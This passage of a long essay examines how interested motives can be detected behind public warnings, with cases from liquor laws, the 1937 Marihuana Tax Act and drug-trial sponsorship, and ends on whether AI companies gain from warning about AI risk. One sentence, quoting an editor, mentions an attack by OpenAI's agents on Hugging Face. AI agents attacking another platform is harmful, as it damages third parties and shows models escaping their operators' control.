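Yandle used Sunday closing as an illustration and produced no records of bootleggers paying politicians. Later writers have looked for evidence in the laws' effects. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites a 2011 finding by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed their Sunday bans. It treats the survival of such an ineffective law as a sign of the bootleggers' influence. This argument is weak, since Baptists wanted people to keep the Sabbath whether or not that prevented accidents, and many old laws survive because nobody bothers to repeal them.

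Better evidence comes from Arkansas, where about half of the 75 counties were "dry" in 2014, meaning they banned alcohol sales. Liquor stores just outside a dry county depend on its residents. The Los Angeles Times (2014) interviewed the owner of one such store, which drew some customers from 60 miles away. She expected to lose badly if a proposal to legalise sales statewide passed. Liquor stores were among the proposal's opponents.

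In *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (2020), the economist Jeremy Horpedahl studied 21 attempts since 1993 to legalise alcohol sales in individual Arkansas counties. He used state ethics filings to identify who paid for each campaign, and news reports and newsletters to identify who spoke for it. Petitioners needed signatures from 38 per cent of a county's registered voters. They collected enough in ten cases, and voters approved legalisation in all ten, so opponents had to stop a petition before it reached the ballot.

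Liquor stores in neighbouring counties gave most of the money for the opposition. Churches and other religious groups gave some, but mainly contributed in other ways. In Craighead County in 2014, stores in two neighbouring counties paid for all of the registered opposition. For the opposing side, a local television station interviewed the director of a religious organisation, who called the people collecting signatures "greedy carpet baggers". In Newton County, a pastor announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed. He said this would let people check for forgeries, though it would also have embarrassed anyone who wanted to sign discreetly.

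The churches and liquor stores seldom made a formal alliance. One pastor in Jacksonville did, after local churches failed to give him enough money. He told a newspaper that the liquor stores "were honest with me, and I was honest with them". Horpedahl concluded that churches often failed when they acted alone and usually succeeded when the stores paid. His 21 cases are too few to measure how much difference the money made, especially since the stores could choose which petitions to fight. But he could identify who paid, whereas most accusations of interested motives rest on who would benefit.

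Yandle's examples from environmental law are mostly about who benefited. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Companies and workers who depended on high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States welcomed the law, as did most environmental groups. Western mines that produced cleaner coal lost much of their advantage. The details of the rule support Yandle's interpretation, because plants could have met a simple emissions limit by buying cleaner coal.

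His account of the northern spotted owl is less convincing. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but wood became so expensive that the company's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent, to $86.6 million. Yandle cites a newspaper report that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own. The company clearly gained and seems to have seen the opportunity, but Yandle gives no evidence that the courts would have decided differently without Weyerhaeuser.

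### The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and marijuana

Government agencies have budgets and powers to protect, even though they have no profits. Sociologists and historians have argued for decades about whether the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics promoted a drug scare for the sake of its budget and powers.

In 1937 Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act, which used a tax and complicated rules to end almost all legal use of the drug. Harry Anslinger, who had led the Federal Bureau of Narcotics since it opened in 1930, was the bill's best-known advocate. While Congress was considering it, he published a magazine article called "Marijuana: Assassin of Youth". George Fisher (2021), in *Racial Myths of the Cannabis War*, counts ten homicides in its six pages. The most famous case was that of Victor Licata, a young man in Florida who had killed his parents, two brothers and a sister with an axe. Anslinger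 blamed marijuana, but left out that the police had tried to have Licata committed as insane a year earlier, and that psychiatrists who examined him after the killings had found him insane, probably through heredity.

In *Outsiders*, Becker used the Act as his main example of moral enterprise. He argued that the Bureau had identified a wrong, found allies, supplied the press with material and so created a new class of outsiders. He was cautious about motive and thought it enough to assume that officials saw an evil that belonged in their jurisdiction and moved to put it there.

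The Bureau dominated public discussion of the drug. Jerome Himmelstein (1983), in *From Killer Weed to Drop-Out Drug*, examined the 22 articles on marijuana that a standard index of American magazines listed between 1935 and 1940. Anslinger had co-written one, seven others named the Bureau or its head as a source, and 16 in all showed its influence. Writers retold the same few crimes and ignored earlier official studies, including one from British India in the 1890s that had found little or no connection between the drug and crime. Himmelstein thought the Bureau had succeeded so easily because few Americans knew anything about marijuana and no organised group had much reason to defend it.

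The sociologist Donald Dickson proposed a different motive in a 1968 article called "Bureaucracy and Morality". He pointed out that the Bureau's yearly appropriation had fallen by roughly a quarter, from about $1.7 million in 1932 to about $1.25 million in 1936. He thought the Bureau reacted as any organisation might, by trying to look more necessary and take on more work. Most of the publicity it inspired came after the Act, which also suggested to him a bureaucratic motive. He argued that a moralist would persuade the public that the drug was evil before seeking a law, while a bureaucrat would secure new powers first and then build support for them.

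### Did the Bureau want the law?

Becker and Dickson disagreed about why the Bureau campaigned for the Act, but both assumed the campaign was the Bureau's idea. The historian David Musto questioned that assumption in *The 1937 Marijuana Tax Act* (1972), after reading the Bureau's reports and Anslinger's papers and interviewing Anslinger in 1970.

In the early 1930s the Bureau played the problem down. In a 1932 report, it complained that newspaper stories tended to "magnify the extent of the evil" and said that use of the drug might not have grown very much. Anslinger wanted the states to deal with the problem, and he was still recommending this in January 1937, a few months before he asked Congress for a federal law.

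According to Musto, the pressure came from the Southwest, where many people associated marijuana with Mexican immigrants and blamed both for violent crime. The Depression had made the immigrants even less welcome. In 1936 a newspaper editor in Alamosa, Colorado, wrote to the Bureau on behalf of local officials and civic leaders to ask for help against the drug. He described most of the area's Spanish-speaking residents as "low mentally" and admitted that officials feared what marijuana might do more than what it had done. Anslinger recalled that complaints like this went from local police to state governors and then to the Treasury, which oversaw the Bureau.

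The Bureau had practical reasons to be reluctant. Heroin had no legal uses, so agents could treat anyone who had it as a criminal. Marijuana had a few legitimate uses and grew, in Anslinger's words, "like dandelions". Anslinger also doubted that a federal ban would be constitutional. He first proposed to base one on an international treaty, but other governments rejected the idea at a conference in Geneva in June 1936. The Treasury's chief lawyer then suggested a tax. Anslinger told Musto he had thought that idea "ridiculous".

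Once the Treasury had decided on a law, its officials were determined to get it passed. They had asked the government's medical experts for advice, and Walter Treadway of the Public Health Service replied that marijuana was not addictive in the way that opium was and compared its effects to those of alcohol. The Treasury did not call him to testify. At a planning meeting in January 1937, a Treasury lawyer asked Anslinger whether he had many cases, adding, "horror stories—that's what we want". Anslinger, who had a collection of them, asked a government pharmacologist at the same meeting, Carl Voegtlin, whether the drug caused insanity. Voegtlin told him that prolonged use did so in certain cases.

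The Act brought the Bureau no extra money for several years, but it did bring many easy arrests that the Bureau could show to the public. The Bureau also kept attacking doctors who questioned how dangerous the drug was. Yet Musto found that it put a private group out of business because the group's posters about the "Killer Drug Marihuana" were frightening people in Chicago. He concluded that the Bureau wanted people to believe both that it was fighting a great menace and that it had the menace under control. Becker described the same two interests in his remark about police and crime figures.

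John Galliher and Allynn Walker also doubted, in a 1977 argument, that there was a national crusade before the Act. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, in its *History of Marihuana Legislation*, mentions a publicity campaign in the early 1930s but says that most of the public remained unaware of the drug. Bonnie and Whitebread note in *The Forbidden Fruit and the Tree of Knowledge* that every state had passed some law against marijuana before Congress acted.

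Some of those state laws are older than the Bureau. Fisher traces several in New England to private moral reformers, including Frank Chase of the New England Watch and Ward Society, who campaigned against drugs in Maine and Vermont. In a 2017 dissertation on the drug's history in America since 1840, Adam Rathge also found that the ban's origins were much older and more complicated than the usual story about Anslinger suggests. Fisher also disputes the importance of hostility to Mexicans. He thinks lawmakers mainly feared for white children, and that Anslinger knew it. In "Assassin of Youth", Anslinger gave none of the 18 marijuana-smoking attackers and thieves a racial label, but he called all except one of them young or a boy. His private files were full of racial stories, so he may have left race out of the article because he expected fear for children to persuade more people.

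### Reading motives from results

All these writers were explaining the same law, which is little help in deciding which of them is right. A moral crusader would have wanted the law, and so would an official worried about his budget. A reluctant official under orders would have defended it in public just as firmly, and might have exaggerated even more if he was afraid of losing.

Dickson's budget figures are evidence that the Bureau had a motive, but Congress cut the budgets of many federal agencies during the Depression, and most of them did not start warning about a new threat. Musto's finding that the Act brought no new money does not prove Dickson wrong, since the Bureau may have hoped for an increase that never came. A doubled budget would not have proved him right either, because agencies often get more money when they take on more work, whatever their reasons for taking it on.

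The timing of the Bureau's publicity is also hard to interpret. Dickson saw the late publicity as a sign of bureaucratic calculation, but a Bureau that never wanted the law might also have kept quiet until it had to enforce it. Himmelstein's evidence complicates both readings, because he dates the start of the Bureau's publicity about a marijuana menace to late 1934, well before the Act but after officials and newspapers in Louisiana and the Southwest had begun to warn about the drug.

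Documents written before the decision are more useful, because their writers did not yet know the outcome. In 1932 the Bureau accused newspapers of exaggerating the menace of marijuana. An agency looking for a new menace would hardly have done that, and the Bureau had no obvious reason to pretend it was unworried. Anslinger's recollections deserve less trust, because he gave them in 1970, when many people blamed him for the law and he had good reason to say it had been someone else's idea.

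Even with the documents, it is unclear whether Anslinger was sincere. Voegtlin had given him a medical reason to believe in some of the danger. But Rebecca Carroll, whose study of Anslinger's papers Fisher cites, found reports there that marijuana was not harmful, and thought he had altered one of them to fit his views. He may have suppressed evidence he knew to be sound, or been so sure of the danger that he thought the reports were mistaken.

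## How can an interested motive be shown, and what would it prove?

Most people who warn about a technology leave far fewer records than Anslinger did. An observer can still ask when the speaker came to believe the warning, what they gave up for it, whether people with no stake agree, how the speaker behaves in private, and whether the warning changes when the speaker's stake does. The answers should differ for the four versions of Ruth, the heating engineer.

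| Evidence | She does not believe her warning | She believes it because it pays | A funder picked her for her belief | Only someone else profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The warning starts after the stake | The belief grows after the stake | The belief comes first, the fame after the funding | The belief comes first |
| Cost | She gives up little | She may give up a lot once convinced | She may give up a lot | She may give up a lot |
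| People with no stake | Mostly unworried | Less worried than she is | Less worried than the speakers the public hears | Perhaps as worried as she is |
| Private conduct | Contradicts the warning | Fits the warning | Fits the warning | Hers fits the warning, the other party's follows its profits |
| Change of stake | She stops or reverses | She softens slowly, if at all | She keeps her opinion but loses her platform | She carries on, the other party leaves |

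These are only tendencies. For instance, if the stove is dangerous, engineers with no stake may agree with Ruth even if she is lying.

### When did the belief begin?

Suppose Ruth called the stove dangerous in her notebooks as an apprentice, ten years before she opened her inspection firm. The fees cannot have caused that opinion. If her first worried entry dates from the month after she opened the firm, that raises both the chance that she is lying and the chance that the fees led her to believe the stove is dangerous. But she may also have discovered the danger at work, since inspectors see the insides of more stoves than other engineers do.

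Evidence that researchers held their views before being funded does not rule out selection by funders. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any particular scientist. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that their field rewards merit. A company funds the scientists whose methods happen to produce results it likes, and the money helps them publish more and gain influence. The field then moves towards the company's view, even though a check on dates would show that each scientist held their opinions before the company paid them. A charity that funds only researchers who are worried about a technology could have the same effect in the other direction.

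It can also be unclear when a person's stake began. A student writing a dissertation on stove fumes earns nothing from the danger yet, but may already hope to make a career of studying it.

### What did the speaker give up?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people judge sincerity partly by *credibility enhancing displays*. People learn most of what they know from others, and because lying is easy, anyone who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit. Henrich argued that learners protect themselves by looking for acts that a speaker would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. If a man says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, his listeners have better reason to think he means it, because he would be unlikely to eat it if he thought it was poisonous. Other signals of this kind also rely on acts that believers are more willing to perform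 than pretenders are.

Ruth is probably not lying if she removes the stove from her mother's kitchen, or sells her inspection firm before she starts campaigning. The manufacturer is probably not lying either if he heats his children's bedroom with such a stove.

Displays of this kind are evidence of sincerity but of little else. Henrich used them to explain how religions spread through martyrdom and vows of poverty, but martyrs have died for religions that contradict one another, so they cannot all have been right. The test also does little to distinguish the three sincere versions of Ruth, since someone who slowly came to hold her opinion because of her income may now be willing to suffer for it.

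People can easily overestimate what someone has given up. An engineer who leaves a $90,000-a-year job and then earns $70,000 a year from lectures has lost $20,000 a year, and some people would willingly give up that much for admiration. A lack of sacrifice is also weak evidence of motive. An engineer who thinks a stove is dangerous might keep working for its manufacturer in the hope of getting the design changed.

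### Do people with no stake agree?

If the town's other nineteen engineers earn nothing from inspections and are as worried as Ruth, we don't need her fees to explain her opinion. If they are much calmer, either the fees have influenced her or somebody picked her out because she is unusually worried.

It is hard to find people who are informed but have no stake. Most engineers who understand stove fumes studied them because the fumes worried them or because a manufacturer hired them. People with no connection to stoves may just be repeating what they have heard. Agreement can also be insincere, as in the petition that eight doubters signed under pressure, so an anonymous survey is better evidence than a public letter.

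Experts are not very good at recognising who has a stake, at least among their own colleagues. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists how much they trusted research findings before and after learning of an author's conflict of interest. When an antitrust paper came from someone who had been an expert witness in a similar case, specialists in industrial organisation, the field that covers antitrust, lost less trust than financial economists did. Financial economists lost less trust than those specialists when a financial consultant had written about a trading strategy.

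### What does the speaker do in private?

Private conduct is the most direct evidence of deceit. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) designed an experiment to observe it. Students guessed the value of jars of coins with advice from other students. The advisers could examine each jar closely, while the guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. After giving their advice, all the advisers wrote down their own best estimate and received a bonus if it was close.

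In Cain's dissertation, advisers paid for accuracy recommended a figure that was on average 82 cents above their private estimate. Advisers who profited from high guesses, without the guessers knowing it, recommended a figure $3.32 above theirs. Their private estimates were also about a dollar higher than the other group's. That difference was small enough to be chance, but it may mean that some of them had begun to believe the higher figures. Most of their exaggeration was the gap between their recommendations and their own private estimates, which they could have recognised.

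Ruth has no financial incentive to write down what she really thinks, so an observer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether she lets her own family use the stove and what she writes in her letters. For an organisation, lobbying records are often the best substitute, because anyone who hopes to profit from a rule, like Yandle's bootleggers, has to ask for the details that would benefit them. For example, an observer can compare an AI company's public praise of regulation with what it requests when negotiating over a particular bill.

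Private documents usually become public through lawsuits, leaks or historical research, and whoever releases them may choose the most embarrassing ones. Private doubt also doesn't prove that someone lied. If Ruth tells a friend she is 60 per cent sure the stove is dangerous and tells the council that it is dangerous, she has overstated her confidence, but she still believes the warning.

### What happens when the stake changes?

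If an interest is distorting a claim, the claim should change when the interest does. The economist Tamar Oostrom applied this test to drug trials in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). She compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker was a sponsor.

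Oostrom then looked for the cause of the gap. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar patients, doses and lengths. But trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and most of the gap disappeared when she added unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. So the bias came mainly from choosing which genuine results to publish, much as the trade association chose Ruth from among twenty engineers.

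The test is less conclusive for one person. People rarely change jobs at random, and someone who leaves a company and then criticises it may have left because of an opinion formed there. A former insider can also gain a new interest in place of the old one, such as selling a book that criticises the company. If Ruth sells her firm and keeps warning, she was probably not lying for the fees. But the fees may have given her a habit of reading every doubtful measurement as a bad one, and she could easily keep that habit after the income stops.

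### The genetic fallacy and arguments from bias

Suppose the council obtains Ruth's letters and proves that she wanted the inspection fees. Anyone who concludes that the stove is therefore safe commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The tobacco industry, which stood to benefit from evidence of another cause of lung cancer, once supported the research of Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the US National Cancer Institute who studied asbestos. But Hueper's methods were sound and the link he established between asbestos and lung cancer was real, as *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out, so a reader who rejected the finding because of the funding would have been wrong.

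Ignoring motives altogether would be just as foolish. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career studying the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker rather than what the speaker has said. According to Scientific American's summary of his view, the argument is fair when the personal fact is relevant to the conclusion, though textbooks used to list it simply as a fallacy. Walton also thought that bias was not always a fault, since everybody expects a lawyer, for example, to argue for one side. The charge of bias becomes serious when a speaker claims to be weighing the evidence impartially, because a biased person is less likely to have considered both sides. Even then the argument is *defeasible*, meaning that it holds only until someone gives a good answer to it.

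Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains that a motive is relevant when listeners have to take a premise on trust, as they usually must for some part of an argument. If Ruth says that she measured dangerous fumes in twelve kitchens and nobody else was present, her fees are a good reason to doubt the measurements. If council staff borrow her instrument and get the same readings, her fees no longer matter, because nobody is relying on her word. Her motive has no bearing on whether the readings show a danger, because any competent person can check that reasoning.

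*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) examines a more sweeping attack, the claim that something in a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a position at all. If a critic persuades the town that no inspector may speak about stoves, the town will no longer hear from the people who know most about them, however good their measurements are.

Ad hominem attacks are effective even when they are unfair. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 college students and 199 other adults read scientific claims followed by criticism. Attacking the scientist appeared to lower belief in the claims about as much as attacking the evidence. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that people's biases can make an attack seem effective even when they recognise that it is irrelevant.

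### How much should a motive lower belief?

Readers can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much weight to give a warning. The weight depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose each of 1,000 towns has its own model of stove, and 100 of the models are dangerous. Before anyone speaks, a given town's stove has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Each town has a careful engineer who warns with probability 0.8 if the stove is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. These engineers give 80 correct warnings, and 90 false ones in the 900 safe towns. Of the 170 towns that hear a warning, 80 have a dangerous stove, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 10 to 47 per cent.

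Engineers who need the inspection fees might instead warn with probability 0.9 if the stove is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe. This would produce 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones, so the chance of danger after a warning would be 90 in 630, or 14 per cent. These engineers would miss fewer dangerous stoves than the careful ones, but their warnings would carry much less information.

If an engineer would give the warning in every town, the warning leaves the chance of danger at 10 per cent. Proving a motive can therefore remove a warning's value as evidence, but cannot by itself make the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone spoke. The chance would fall below 10 per cent only if the engineer were more inclined to warn about safe stoves than dangerous ones, and a desire for fees would not ordinarily cause that. Silence from engineers who need the fees does lower the chance of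 danger, to about 3 per cent, because they stay silent in 10 dangerous towns and 360 safe ones.

Reassurance from an interested party works the same way. If manufacturers call the stove safe in all 900 safe towns and in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, their assurance should lower a town's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to about 9.

Selection can weaken a warning even when the speaker is completely honest. Suppose each town has a stove with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and twenty engineers who judge it independently. Each engineer would call a dangerous stove dangerous 80 per cent of the time and a safe one dangerous 5 per cent of the time. A warning from an engineer chosen at random raises the chance of danger to 64 per cent. But a trade association that looks for a worried engineer will find at least one in almost every town with a dangerous stove, and also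 in about 64 per cent of towns with a safe one. If residents learn only that the association found a worried engineer, the chance of danger rises to only about 15 per cent. They could recover the lost information by asking the other nineteen engineers.

In a real dispute nobody knows these probabilities, and a hostile critic can always assume that the speaker would have said the same thing regardless. Evidence about how people with interested motives have behaved in other cases puts some limit on such guesses.

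### How strongly do interests bias claims?

Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers have run thousands of trials with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (latest version 2017), covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

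The sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Their written conclusions, however, matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the difference in results. Oostrom's study suggests why, since those checks examine trials one at a time and cannot reveal the ones a company did not publish. She also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker rivals to test them against, so the difference has more than one cause.

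More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Part of this difference could be because companies are more willing to fund a trial alone when they expect the drug to succeed.

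Interests have more influence where researchers have more freedom. Barrios and colleagues combined medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that, among observational studies, which have no random assignment, the odds of a significant result were 22 times higher with industry sponsorship. The difference was much smaller for randomised trials. Forecasts about unbuilt technology leave even more room for judgement than observational studies do, and so probably for bias. But nearly all this evidence concerns companies that want their own products to look good, so it is direct evidence about interested reassurance and applies to interested alarm only by analogy.

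### Do listeners make the right allowance?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore designed the coin-jar experiment mainly to test whether telling listeners about an adviser's stake helps them, and found that disclosure made the advice worse. In one version, guessers saw a note in large type under the advice, saying that the adviser would earn more from a high guess. The average jar held $18.16. Advisers recommended $16.48 when they were paid for accuracy, $20.16 when they had a hidden interest in high guesses, and $24.16 when that interest was disclosed.

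The researchers suggest this may be because advisers feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned, or because they exaggerate more when they expect the listener to discount what they say. Guessers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than guessers whose advisers were paid for accuracy, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. They also earned less per round than guessers who were not told, $1.25 against $1.59, although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

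One drawback of using coins was that students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident, and sensibly discounting it could lead them further away. The researchers later used house prices, which people guess better, and reported further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah repeated the main one in 2019, and FORRT, an online atlas of replications, lists her attempt as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their interest. Like the original, though, her study found little or no evidence that disclosure made the listeners' estimates less accurate.

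Other experiments have also produced different results for advisers. In one, reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not expect listeners to react much to disclosure and did not find deception more acceptable after it. A few experiments have even found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, for example because advisers who knew that the true value lay in a narrow range gave figures outside it. Cain has an academic stake in this dispute, but the objection is reasonable because, outside a laboratory, listeners rarely learn the true value and most biased advisers believe what they say. Cain and Banker think the public goes wrong by picturing a conflict of interest as a bribe. People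 who expect corruption may see no reason to discount the advice of a doctor who is sincere.

Listeners may also follow advice they have stopped trusting. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments which found that people could feel pressed to comply after an adviser disclosed an interest, because they did not want to frustrate that interest. A patient in a doctor's office is more likely to feel this pressure than someone reading about a dangerous technology in the news.

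Barrios and colleagues give a more favourable picture of listeners. On average, a conflict of interest lowered trust in a paper's findings by 28 per cent, which they judge roughly in line with the bias other researchers have measured. However, their participants knew the survey was about conflicts of interest and only had to state how much they trusted a finding, whereas the coin-jar guessers had to turn their distrust into a number. The size of a payment made little difference, with a consulting fee of $10,000 lowering trust by 37 per cent and one of $1 million by 44 per cent. People reacted much more strongly to who controlled the evidence. When a company that had supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52 per cent, and when the company gave up that right, trust rose by 12 per cent.

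## Do AI companies profit from warning about their own products?

In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Manufacturers seldom give such warnings about their own products. These executives' warnings have since become more urgent, and more people suspect that the companies gain from them.

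Critics usually have one of three gains in mind. A warning may advertise the product by implying that it is very powerful, distract the public from harm that AI already does, or help the companies obtain rules that burden their competitors. A company could want all three, but evidence that it wants one is little evidence that it wants the others. For example, a company that seeks regulatory capture needs legislators to act on its warnings, while a company that uses fear to impress investors would hope that they don't.

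### Danger as advertising

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the alarm about AI is an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's examples, editors, bishops and politicians condemned a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, and that the folk devil is an imagined, superhuman version of those companies' own software. Announcing that a technology could destroy civilisation, they write, "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". The same companies ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China.

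Luccioni and LaCroix also explain why the same people can express both alarm and optimism. The prospect of catastrophe justifies spending on safer systems, and the promise of cures and abundance justifies the rest of the spending. Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). In *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, Brennan (2026) reports that an academic at Trinity College Dublin called one of Anthropic's warnings a "clever marketing trick".

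The timing of some warnings looks suspicious. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The company was then worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), and critics had long accused it of "doom marketing".

But most of this evidence concerns who benefits. Luccioni and LaCroix infer that the companies have a strategy because the warnings suit their interests, and the history of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics shows how unreliable such inferences can be. A more cautious version of the charge doesn't assume a strategy. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) claims that the warnings can double as a sales pitch, which they could do even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

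Whether such warnings work as a sales pitch depends on investors. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports a discussion of this among TechCrunch editors in September 2026. Kirsten Korosec thought that many executives and researchers were truly worried, but that investors might value a company more highly if its models seemed dangerous, because danger implied technical leadership. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, did not look like polished publicity and suggested to him that the companies had not fully mastered their own models.

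Whether Korosec's argument holds depends on how much a warning also raises investors' expectations of regulation. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that a company's AI will transform the economy and make the company worth $4 trillion, and expect it to be worth $200 billion otherwise. They also see a 10 per cent chance of regulation that would halve its value in either case. They should value the company at about $912 billion. Its chief executive then gives a frightening interview. If investors raise the chance of transformation to 25 per cent and the chance of regulation to 30 per cent, the company's value rises to about $978 billion. If they raise the chance of regulation to 50 per cent instead, its value falls to about $863 billion.

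Economists would normally answer this question with an event study. They would compare a company's share price in the hours after a warning with the price that movements in the wider market would predict, and repeat this over many warnings and proposed rules. The method works poorly here because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the years when their warnings attracted the most suspicion. Google and Microsoft did, but AI was only part of their business. The companies also often warned about a model on the day they released it, so a rise in the share price could be due to the model rather than the warning.

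Warnings in a share prospectus are even harder to interpret. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline about a filing in which Anthropic mentioned existential risks to humanity. American securities law makes a company liable for omitting serious risks, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to include the passage whatever the company's executives believed.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

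Warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity are older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that these companies invented the danger to sell AI. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, describes going to stay in 2009 with people near San Francisco who had this fear, and finding about twenty of them locally. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

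That shows the idea is older than the companies, but a chief executive could still have adopted it for new reasons. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a long-standing supporter of AI safety work, therefore looks at what individual leaders said. His main example is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others to discuss how to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI. The record runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said "I mainly work on safety". He worried that companies might neglect safety in an arms race, but hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

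Amodei argued for the same thing inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Hedley was recalling a dispute in which he had taken a side, but his account is evidence of private conduct, with no customers or investors present. It also suggests that at least one senior executive saw talk of catastrophe as a commercial nuisance.

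In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI launched ten months later, so he may already have been thinking about a venture of this kind. Amodei's warnings came eight years before Anthropic was founded, which makes them much harder to explain as part of a plan to sell something.

Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He also cites surveys of researchers and the resignations of company staff. His evidence refutes the claim that Amodei made up the danger to sell AI, but it leaves several other possibilities open. A reader of Grace's post described one of them well, writing that the companies obviously did not invent the danger for hype, but might be using it for that. A company can start mentioning an old belief more often once it becomes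 useful.

Investors could also have selected people who already believed AI was dangerous. Someone who expects AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity will also expect it to be worth a lot of money, and is more likely than most people to start an AI company and persuade others to fund it. AI executives may therefore be more worried about extinction than most people who understand the technology, even if investors did not change Amodei's opinion, just as the trade association that picked Ruth need not have changed Ruth's.

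The dates are also weaker evidence about what the leaders concluded from the danger. Suppose that Ruth, who has feared the stove since she was an apprentice, opens a factory that makes the same kind of stove, because she thinks somebody will make them anyway and hers will be safer. Her fear is older than her factory, but her theory that the town needs the factory is not. In 2017 Amodei wanted companies to cooperate, and four years later he helped to found another competitor. He may have had good reasons, including the disputes he lost with Brockman. But if money has distorted his judgement, it has probably done so in his belief that a careful company should stay at the front of the race.

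### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harm?

The charge that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction comes mostly from people who study harm that AI already does, including discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions. They have quarrelled for years with the researchers who fear catastrophe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe complaints that talk of extinction "hijacks" the debate and takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. They list whether companies benefit from this among the many questions on which people in the field still disagree.

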